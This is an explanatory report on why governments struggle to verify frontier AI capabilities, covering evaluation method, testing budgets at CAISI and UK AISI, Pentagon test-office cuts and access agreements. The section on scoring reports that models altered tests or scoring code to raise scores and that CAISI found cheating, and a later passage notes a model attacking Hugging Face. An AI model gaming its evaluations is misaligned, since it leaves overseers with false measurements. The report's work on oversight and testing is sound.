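# Why governments struggle to verify what frontier AI systems can do: testing budgets, independent evaluation and missing benchmarks

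## What checking a capability claim involves

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Governments buy these models, restrict some of them and regulate their developers, but they rely on those same developers for much of what they know about the models. A developer normally publishes a system card with each new model, a document that reports the model's test results and safeguards. Many of the statements in it are capability claims, meaning claims that the model can or cannot do a stated kind of task at a stated level. Checking such a claim involves test and evaluation, the planned measurement of whether a system does what its maker claims and works in its intended use.

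Suppose a developer writes in a system card that its new model solves 80% of a set of 100 cyber tasks. In each task the model acts as an agent, using software tools over many steps to find a "flag", a piece of text that the testers have hidden in a target computer system. A government official has to decide whether her department should buy the model to look for weak points in its own networks, and whether to warn hospitals and power companies that attackers may soon use it against theirs. Before she relies on the 80% figure for either decision, she must answer five questions. Is the tested model the one the company will deploy? Had the model already seen the tasks? Which software and how much effort did the testers use? Who scored the runs, and how? Does the result carry over to the use she has in mind?

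### Five questions about one figure

A model exists in several versions before release, and they behave differently. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a statement of method from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, lists what a tester needs: a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, alongside the version for release; the ability to switch safeguards on and off; and access for fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. If the 80% came from the helpful-only version, the department might buy a product that refuses some of the work it needs. If it came from the version with safeguards, an attacker who gets around them may do better than 80%. The final version also often arrives late, and UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an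 earlier model that resembles the one for release, although how closely the two must match remains an open scientific question. A developer who adds web search after release changes the system that the official measured, so the result can go out of date. When a model runs only on the company's servers, a tester needs the developer to grant access or a law to compel it.

The 80% would mean much less if the tasks had been in the model's training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and once its items circulate online, they or close copies of them can end up in training data, which researchers call contamination. The remedy is a held-out test, whose items the testers keep secret. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, worked with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for public and private customers, on a set of 600 chemistry questions named DualChem.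 In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale's policy chief Max Fenkell argues that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. The article reports that the best of roughly 30 frontier models answered about 67% of the new questions correctly. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began a wider programme on the same principle in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the programme would grade models in select areas on exclusive data.

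Held-out test tasks are hard to keep secret, because the developer receives every task that government staff run on its servers. UK AISI therefore wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests. Without such a guarantee, a cautious tester would have to assume that the tasks were no longer secret after a single use.

A language model cannot attack a network on its own, so testers put it in a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and number of attempts. They also spend time on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Both affect the score. Effort is easiest to see in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI reports that, on its own suite of narrow cyber tasks, models solved around 8% of the tasks only when testers allowed them at least 10 million tokens, and some of those took up to 50 million. In the invented case,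 a government team that stopped every run short of 10 million tokens might count 72 solved tasks where the developer counted 80, without either having made a mistake. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by UK AISI and the security firm Irregular, concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in this field.

More effort does not always produce a better test. In one series of cyber tests, UK AISI capped each run at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the institute found that without the cap, models succeeded too often for it to calculate the measure at all. This is close to saturation, where top models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Elicitation can also inflate a score if engineers tune the harness on the same tasks they later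 count, so UK AISI keeps the two sets apart. The institute concedes that it is still a long way from being able to claim that it gets as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker would. A quick automated round takes it one to two weeks, including reporting, and a full examination with outside experts takes several weeks. Officials without engineers and computing power have to take the developer's harness on trust.

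A program can score a run by checking whether the agent found the flag, but agents sometimes reach the flag, or the score, in a way the testers never intended. NIST cites work by METR, a research group that tests frontier models, which saw models alter the tests or the scoring code to get a higher score. CAISI also found cheating in its own evaluations, and NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes the software CAISI built to search the run logs, or transcripts, for more. Scores can also be too low. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faulty tool use, either of which can make an able model look weak. Many of those transcripts were each as long as dozens of pages. NIST warns that reading every transcript by hand can take more time than a team has, while spot checks may miss rare behaviour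 such as cheating.

The same difficulty arises outside cyber work. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who looks only at the final booking would count it as a success, even if the agent made a huge mistake on the way. So the official needs the logs as well as the score, and people who can read the logs.

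Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and breaking into a hospital's systems takes much more than finding flags in a test. ITPro notes that UK AISI's cyber tests include only some of the capabilities a real attack would need, and the institute has found that one model's performance can vary greatly between branches of cyber work. To support the warning to hospitals, the official would want a human uplift study, in which researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. UK AISI runs such studies but considers them too slow to cover every domain. To support the purchase, she would want operational testing, in which typical users try the system under realistic conditions, here her own analysts on her own networks. A mission benchmark, built from the tasks of one military, intelligence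 or infrastructure use, costs less but provides only part of that evidence. Even if the developer measured its 80% score honestly, the score can't replace any of these tests.

### Three purposes of government testing

Governments test AI models to find dangerous capabilities, to check that a product works for a buyer, and to compare the models of rival countries. Deciding whether to buy a model therefore calls for different tests than deciding whether to warn about its dangers.

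A team looking for dangerous capabilities tries to find the most a model can do, with safeguards off, large budgets and specialists in weapons or intrusion using it. That result is of little use to a buyer, who needs to know how the version on sale performs with its safeguards on, when ordinary staff use it at a running cost the department can afford. CAISI has begun to do some of this second kind of evaluation through an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency. NIST describes the work as support for evaluation during procurement for USAi, a federal AI service.

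When comparing models from different countries, it is most important to test every model with the same harness and the same cap, even if the cap hides some of what the strongest models can do. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is one such comparison. The British and American institutes ran Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and other models on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a complete working attack. CAISI had evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April. DeepSeek published that model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so testers could run it on their own machines without asking permission. American officials can therefore examine some Chinese models more freely than they can examine the closed models of American companies.

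An organization equipped to test one capability may be unable to test another. A laboratory with hackers, chemists and a large computing budget may be well placed to estimate what a terrorist could do with a model, but it cannot find out whether the model helps an army headquarters plan an operation if it has no headquarters staff or military exercise to test it with.

### The bodies that do the testing

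CAISI began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that was to assess the risks of AI and publish safety benchmarks. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, shifted its focus to American competitiveness and foreign threats. NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing, working through voluntary agreements. It got its third name in autumn 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*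 are largely those of 2025 with the new term substituted. They include unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities and assessments of "adversary" systems, so the center has at least two of the three purposes on its list.

UK AISI was founded in the same month of 2023 and replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" in February 2025. It studies misuse, attempts at autonomous action, effects on society and the strength of safeguards, and has tested models both before and after release. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. Its main job is to supervise general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and testing is secondary.

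The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence and cyber agency, has only recently taken on a role in this work. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to set up a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities and has the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside party to catch errors.

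Two more offices are in the Pentagon. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which the department formed in 2022 from older data and AI units, promotes the use of AI across the armed forces and has published guidance on how to test it. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves test plans for the weapons programmes on its oversight list, observes the tests and reports the results to Congress. Congress deliberately set up the office so that its staff do not promote the systems they judge.

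### Why Congress made weapons testing independent

Until 1983 the Pentagon's test director reported to the under secretary who also oversaw weapons development. *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* (Asman, 1983), a short paper from the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, describes the results: the department tested weapons against easy targets in non-hostile settings, and officials lowered performance standards after a poor showing and compressed schedules to speed up purchases. A congressional staffer compared the department to "students who not only grade their own exams, but make them up as well."

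The problem was by then well known. A presidential panel had reviewed weapons buying in 1970, and a year later Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard took up the question of how to organise testing, according to Defense AT&L (2014). He chose to have a test director with broad duties inside the department, but this did not settle the matter. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), traces the 1983 law to rifles that jammed in Vietnam and to the test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. POGO says elsewhere that Congress had been getting its information through a bureaucracy with a stake in production. Pentagon leaders and the defense industry fought the new office, according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*.

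The law that came out of this, now in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, addresses the conflict of interest by making the director independent of every official responsible for acquisition. The president appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The director may take views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, send observers to any operational test, and see all department records and data the work requires. The director also reports to Congress every year, with an unclassified version if the main report is classified. The law defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions, for use "by typical military users".

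Asman expected critics to object that a new office would slow weapons purchases, and replied that it would delay only weapons that did not work. That reply assumes tests can identify those weapons, which is a safer assumption for a gun than for a language model. The director is also entitled only to the Defense Department's records, but a private company holds most of the relevant data on a frontier model.

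### Four candidate explanations

The 1983 paper criticized the use of test funds to cover cost overruns, how little real authority the test director had, unrealistic tests and haste. People give much the same four explanations for the weakness of AI testing.

Advocates of larger budgets attribute the difficulty to governments not paying for the engineers, computing power and secret test sets that the work requires. If that is the main cause, better-funded testers should be able to answer questions that poorer ones cannot. UK AISI and CAISI are a natural comparison because UK AISI's budget is about eight times as large, according to the Associated Press.

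Testers also need access and authority. Even with enough funds and staff, they may depend on a developer's goodwill for the right version of the model, enough time with it, and permission to publish. In that case, more funding would improve their equipment but could still leave them with no model to test, or the wrong one.

The measurement science may also be too immature for either money or legal powers to produce a dependable answer yet. The testers lend this some support. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge", and UK AISI considers the field too young for independent tests to certify that a system is safe.

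Finally, officials may have chosen speed, knowing that they would check less. In the June 2026 order, the White House said that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and that the order's section on frontier models should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. This explanation is hard to separate from the others, because a government that prefers speed will probably also spend little on testing and ask for few powers. A small budget is therefore better evidence that underinvestment is a cause when officials wanted the checks but could not pay for them.

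## Budgets, staffing and audits of government testing offices

CAISI is the closest example of a center where officials want to check AI models but lack the money. The White House's science adviser has told Congress that the center could use more resources, and the administration has requested them, but Congress has not yet provided any. The Pentagon is also short of testers, though its shortage did not begin with a lack of money. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut a test office that already had positions and funding, and managers have left most positions in a small responsible AI office unfilled.

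### CAISI's budget since 2024

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, 2026. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the center received the same amount in each of the two previous fiscal years. It also had a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a pool of federal money for upgrading agencies' computer systems. If it drew on the loan evenly, it had about $15 million to spend in each of those years.

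A larger figure, $55 million, covers all AI activity at NIST, including general research on AI and how to measure it. It therefore does not show how much CAISI can spend on testing frontier models. If a test engineer costs the government $250,000 a year with benefits and overheads, the smaller sum of $10 million would pay for only 40 engineers and leave nothing for computing power, outside specialists or secret test sets.

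CAISI cannot count on a second loan. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that both chambers' spending bills would add only $5 million to the modernization fund in fiscal 2027 for the whole federal government, half of what CAISI alone borrowed. From February 2024 the fund's managers required agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, and since May 2025 they have given priority to full repayment. CAISI may therefore have to repay part of its loan from later budgets. Even if it does not, another $10 million appropriation would leave the center with about a third less to spend in 2027 than in 2026.

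### The fiscal 2027 request in Congress

The administration requested $27 million for CAISI for fiscal 2027. That is nearly three times the old appropriation, but only 80% more than the center had in 2026 if half of the loan is counted. Two kinds of law affect whether CAISI gets the money. An authorization sets out an agency's duties and the sums Congress may give it, and an appropriation provides the funds.

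On June 25, 2026, the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill that would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorize $20 million a year, less than the administration wanted. Obernolte thought the center would need closer to $100 million, not far from an outside estimate of $84 million. He offered an amendment for the higher sum but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

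The proposed sum may have grown by late November. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, describes a House Republican AI bill that would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Its sponsors hope to pass it before January 3, 2027, when the new Congress meets with a Democratic majority in the House. Either the sponsors have raised the amount since the summer, or the newspaper is describing a broader bill than the one the science committee approved. In both cases, CAISI would receive no money until Congress also passed an appropriation.

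The appropriation has stalled in Congress. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 for a bill that would cut funding for a group of science agencies, including NIST, by 31%, according to Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026). The Senate has only a draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), which is dated November 12 and marked for staff use in preparing for a committee vote. A summary, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and has no separate line for CAISI. Even the full $27 million for CAISI would be only about 2.5% of that total, so NIST could be well funded while CAISI's budget stayed the same.

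The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11, 2026. Stopgaps normally keep agencies at the previous year's rate of spending. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026), drawing on the news site SpacePolicyOnline, noted in November that the Senate committee's chair had not announced when or whether the committee would meet to debate its bills. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* appeared alongside a report that Congress had not yet agreed on overall spending totals for the year. At the start of December, two months into the fiscal year it was meant to fund, the $27 million was still only a request.

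There is little sign that anyone involved opposes a larger CAISI. At a House hearing in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that the center would benefit from more resources. That same week, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, and Obernolte cited the attack as a reason for urgency. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to increase the center's funding, according to the Associated Press. CAISI seems to lack the money because it is a small item in a large spending bill that the parties dispute for other reasons.

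Kratsios explained the need mainly as a recruitment problem. People who can test frontier models can easily earn more at private companies, and he wanted CAISI to be able to bring in talented people for limited "tours of duty". Higher pay would help with that, but it would do less about the turnover at the top, which would also give engineers reason to worry about taking a temporary post. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

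### The British and European comparisons

UK AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI. The Associated Press reports an eightfold difference, which would put the British budget at roughly $80 million a year. Another comparison gives UK AISI almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Both ratios may describe the same British budget, because $80 million is eight times CAISI's $10 million appropriation but only a little over five times the $15 million it had with the loan. Without an official British figure for the same year, it is safer to say that UK AISI has between five and eight times CAISI's funding.

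If the gap in staff is smaller than the gap in budget, the British institute also spends more per employee. Some of that extra money may go to pay, but testing offices also have to buy computing time. With its smaller budget, CAISI can afford fewer of the long runs that cyber tests require, however good its engineers are.

The comparison still overstates the difference in testing. UK AISI's budget also pays for research on safeguards and on AI's effects on society. The two governments' financial years start six months apart, and exchange rates also affect the ratio. American spending on model tests is also larger than CAISI's budget, since the NSA now has a role in testing under the June 2026 order. The NSA's budget is classified, so outsiders cannot include its spending in the total.

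The EU AI Office is even harder to compare. It is mainly a supervisor, so its total budget and headcount include lawyers and policy officials who never run tests. A useful figure would count only its technical evaluators and the money it pays to outside laboratories. Comparing its totals with CAISI's would overstate Europe's testing capacity.

### Why Hegseth cut the operational test office

The Pentagon's operational test office already existed and had funding, but on May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered it to give up any redundant or legally unnecessary functions and reduce its civilian workforce. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* quotes him as writing that an internal review had found work that did not support "operational agility or resource efficiency" and that affected the department's ability to get the best weapons to troops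 quickly. He estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year.

That $300 million saving is thirty times CAISI's annual appropriation. Most of it would have to come from contractors and other spending rather than salaries. Even by the highest count, Hegseth removed 96 civilian posts, and each would have to cost more than $3 million a year to account for the full sum. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the memo ended contractor support within seven days and left the office with a single senior executive post.

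Hegseth had grounds for complaining that weapons arrive slowly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency that works for Congress, found in June 2025 that 79 major weapons programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability. Six years earlier, the average for 82 programmes had been 10 years. But GAO does not blame the testers. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit of Pentagon test policy published that December, argues that programmes often start from unrealistic plans, including optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will perform in tests. When the tests reveal problems, programme managers cite the tests as the reason for the delay. If GAO is right, a programme with fewer testers may deliver weapons to troops sooner, but the weapons will still have their defects.

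GAO proposes involving testers earlier. For the December audit, it compared the department's test policies with four practices it had observed at leading companies. These companies bring testers in when they first plan a product, test in repeated short rounds, give testers the designers' digital models of the product, and collect feedback from users throughout. GAO staff visited one test organization in each of the Army, Navy and Air Force and read documents from eight weapons programmes. They looked at policies more than guidance because officials can generally ignore guidance.

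The Pentagon's policies for buying software and meeting urgent needs contained parts of these practices. Its policies for major programmes and for a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition mostly did not, although those two routes account for most weapons spending. The department fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

A frontier model that the Pentagon buys as software would fall under one of the better policies, at least on paper. Early involvement would be especially useful there, because once the department has signed a contract, its testers can get particular versions of the model and the logs of its runs only if the company agrees. A bigger test budget would not by itself correct a policy that brings testers in too late, so the December audit is evidence that money alone does not explain weak testing. However, the department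 would have to pay for the digital tools and highly skilled staff that its own plans for better testing call for.

In November 2025 Hegseth told the Pentagon to modernize its test infrastructure and to reduce test oversight. GAO had sent the Pentagon its draft audit several months earlier and did not assess the new instructions.

### The operational test office after the cut

The fullest account of what followed is GAO's audit *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on June 30, 2026. From January to June that year, GAO examined the office's staffing data from before and after Hegseth's memo. It also interviewed officials from the test office, the deputy secretary's office and the Pentagon service that handled the layoffs. To learn what happened to contractor support, it read documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center that supplies the office with analysts.

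The audit's figures for authorized civilian posts are below. The totals are sums of the rows.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
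| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The office lost two thirds of its posts in a month and had recovered to about half of the original number by January 2026. Breaking Defense and Defense News give a higher starting figure of 126 authorized posts, which may include units that the table leaves out. Breaking Defense reports that 106 of those posts were filled. All the sources agree that 30 posts remained. Between June and October 2025 the office issued six rounds of layoff notices, and a stopgap spending law then halted layoffs across the government in November.

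Staffing recovered unevenly. The cyber assessment programme had nine of its ten posts back by January, while land warfare had five of 19. Of all the groups in the table, cyber assessment does the work closest to testing frontier models, so the lasting losses are mostly in groups whose work is less related to it.

The list of weapons programmes that the office oversees also became shorter. It had grown from 237 programmes in fiscal 2021 to 266 in 2023, stood at 265 in 2024 and fell to 173 in 2025. GAO found several causes for the drop, so it cannot all be blamed on the layoffs. The Pentagon had cancelled some programmes or merged them with others, and the office had decided that others no longer needed its oversight. The office's decisions are the hardest cause to interpret, because an office that has just lost most of its staff has a motive to decide that it has less to oversee. Breaking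 Defense instead reports that 173 programmes were on the list in May 2025 and that 90 were removed afterwards. GAO's series shows a fall of 92 that ends at 173, so the newspaper has probably subtracted the same programmes twice.

Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorized post rose from about three before the cut to nearly six just after it, and was a little under four in January 2026. These ratios are rough because the post totals include administrative staff and leave out military officers. Some of the office's action officers, who each assess particular weapons programmes, told the auditors that they had been given more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know, or both. Breaking Defense reported that the office had lost expertise in fields including electronic warfare, the jamming and deception of enemy sensors and communications.

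According to GAO, staff also had trouble accessing test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, because the Institute for Defense Analyses ran the database. GAO suggested that the Pentagon might need its own database. The office had also lost some of its secure rooms, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

The action officers also feared that the armed services could use the middle tier of acquisition to avoid certain tests under realistic conditions. The law requires the office to approve operational test plans for major defense programmes, and GAO asked whether Congress should write an explicit requirement for other programmes. The question also matters for AI, because Congress defines a major defense programme largely by its cost, and a subscription to a commercial model will rarely cost enough to qualify. Hegseth told the office to drop any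 work the law didn't require, which would probably have included any oversight of such a subscription.

### What the staffing figures can establish

GAO's figures are good evidence of how many posts the office had, how many programmes it watched and when it lost access to its data, but they do not show that any particular weapon reached troops with a defect that a larger office would have caught. The action officers said that the risk of undocumented shortfalls had increased. They are well placed to know, though the loss of their colleagues' jobs may have affected their view, and GAO reports their judgment of the risk rather than a count of failures. A stronger test of the cut would compare the flaws the office found in similar weapons before and after 2025, but this may have to wait because many weapons take years to reach operational testing.

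Most of the programmes on the list are ships, aircraft, vehicles and other conventional weapons, and very little of it is frontier AI. Even if the office got back all 89 posts, it might still have nobody who knows how to elicit a language model's full ability or recognize a contaminated benchmark. The audit is therefore indirect evidence of underinvestment in AI testing. The Pentagon weakened the office that would naturally run independent tests of military AI while it was adopting more AI.

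CAISI's budget figures have the same limit. They show that the center has few resources for its task, but not that with $27 million it would have produced valid tests of the capabilities officials care about. If the measurement science is as immature as NIST and UK AISI say, some of the new money would pay for more runs of benchmarks that do not measure the right thing, though it could also pay for research to improve them.

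The two cases suggest different motives. The Pentagon still had money for operational testing when Hegseth wrote his memo, but he judged that part of it was not worth funding, citing speed and efficiency. The resulting thin staffing is evidence of a deliberate choice of speed at least as much as of underinvestment. CAISI's case is closer to ordinary neglect, since there is broad agreement that the center needs more resources but no law provides them.

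### Empty posts in the responsible-AI office

GAO's third audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, deals with AI directly. It covers what the Pentagon calls "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy so that the armed forces will adopt them faster. The Chief Digital and AI Office leads this work. Its Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and to remove policies that slow adoption.

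The division received authority in 2023 to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The department reported 378 uses of AI that month, though the armed services and defense agencies carry out most of the work themselves and the division mainly provides guidance. That guidance was behind schedule, with 29 of the 64 tasks in a 2022 plan still incomplete in April 2026.

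This audit comes closer than the others to linking a staff shortage to a result. The division runs a council where parts of the department discuss problems with responsible AI, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work, including guidance on generative AI, had kept the division from organizing meetings. Four parts of the department told GAO they had difficulties during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. The gap began before Hegseth took office in January 2025, so his preference for speed cannot be the whole explanation. Part of the problem was organizational. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports GAO's warning that the council could stall again without a charter that assigns duties and sets a schedule, which would cost almost nothing to write.

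GAO also surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. Most said their teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's principles. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their projects' requirements did not match those principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continue to monitor the system after deployment. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying for anyone who relies on a test result, since a developer can change a model after the test. Six of the ten had identified risks in using their systems in the field, which could be a good sign because a team has to look for risks to find them.

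GAO's sample of ten projects out of 378 was not random and is too small to describe the whole department. Some projects were too early in development to be expected to have every safeguard. The survey covered many kinds of AI, so it provides little evidence about frontier models. The principles also have limited force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, pointed out that they come from a memo, not a binding department instruction.

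The division has little reason to expect growth under the Pentagon's wider strategy. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that put speed first. It also redefined responsible AI, which is part of what the division promotes, as using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The department also has a 30-day rule for deploying new models. On September 21, 2026, three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that recent events had made them increasingly concerned that agencies were putting rapid adoption of AI ahead of effective governance.

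Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should count as the same thing as AI that works in operations, since good testing shows users where a system is strong and where it fails. GAO similarly argued that a fully staffed division would help the Pentagon adopt AI faster. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the shortage, but officials at the Chief Digital and AI Office had already told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the seven vacancies while the office was reorganizing. In August 2025, the office had moved from the deputy secretary's direct supervision to that of the under secretary for research and engineering, one level down.

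## What testers may see, require and publish

More money would let CAISI hire engineers and run longer tests, but it would not give the center a right to examine anyone's model. CAISI tests American models because their developers have agreed to it, and the executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 keeps participation voluntary. That same month, White House officials told the center to stop publishing model assessments. The European Commission, by contrast, has had the power since August 2, 2026 to demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses.

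### CAISI's agreements with five developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024. On May 5, 2026, NIST announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the administration's AI policy. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson who called these "updated MOUs", or memoranda of understanding. Such memoranda usually record what the parties intend to do, and neither party can enforce them in court.

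*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes the main terms of these agreements. Government evaluators can test a model before its public release and again after the company deploys it. They can work in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can join them through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

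On paper, this gives CAISI much of what a tester needs. It can compare a model with and without its safeguards, and in a classified setting it can use tasks that draw on secret knowledge of weapons or computer intrusion. But the developer still decides whether and when to hand over the model. If a company sent a version a few days before release, or declined to remove its safeguards, CAISI could ask for more time or access but could not require it. Nothing suggests that any of the five companies has behaved this way. Even so, an official needs to know how much time and access the developer gave before she can judge how much a CAISI result means.

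The agreements also don't cover every developer. Meta is not among the five signatories, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted them as all the major American frontier laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticizes the 2024 agreements for leaving out some frontier companies, and adds that they made no provision for public transparency about the tests.

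Voluntary access has advantages. A company that wants the test to succeed may lend engineers who know how to get the most out of its model, and may share an unfinished version months before any law would require it. A company under legal compulsion might do only the minimum. OpenAI's calls for a stronger CAISI suggest that at least one developer values the voluntary arrangement. But voluntary access is most likely to fail when a result could delay a valuable release, which is also when the government most needs the test.

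Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023, recalls in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the government needed evaluation teams working inside and alongside the developers, but that the original team had "neither the funding nor the access" to do it. By his account, a larger budget alone would not have been enough. He thinks the gap remains. Taylor now runs a company that develops AI with checkable outputs, so he has a commercial interest in verification.

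### Section 3 of the June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409 created a second route for testing, separate from CAISI's agreements and run mainly by security agencies. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, 60 days to set it up. They had to consult several White House officials and, through the director of NIST, the Commerce Department, but the order does not name CAISI.

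The process begins with the classified cyber benchmark, and the agencies must also set the threshold on it for a "covered frontier model". Because only cyber capabilities count, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was not unusually good at breaking into computer systems would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

Under the White House text, the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon representatives before designating a model. NIST is not on this list, although it employs the government's main civilian AI testers. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

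A developer has no way to refuse the label. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation of new technology, objected in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so it gives a company no basis for challenging the label in court. The label by itself imposes no duties, but it could affect how investors and customers see the product.

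Giving the government access is voluntary. Under the text, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development would be covered, and can provide a covered model for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Many news accounts instead describe the period as 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on October 1 and to the public on November 1, the government's access would start no earlier than September 1 and come before the banks' access, which would itself begin a month before public release.

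The order sets no minimum period, so a developer that gave the government two days of access would still have provided it for "up to 30 days". Even 30 days is tight for the kind of examination that takes UK AISI several weeks, because a team that found something alarming in the third week would have little time to repeat the test.

The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to let banks, utilities and hospitals find and repair weak points before attackers get the same model. The partners would, in effect, also test the model on real systems, but the order does not require them to report what they find.

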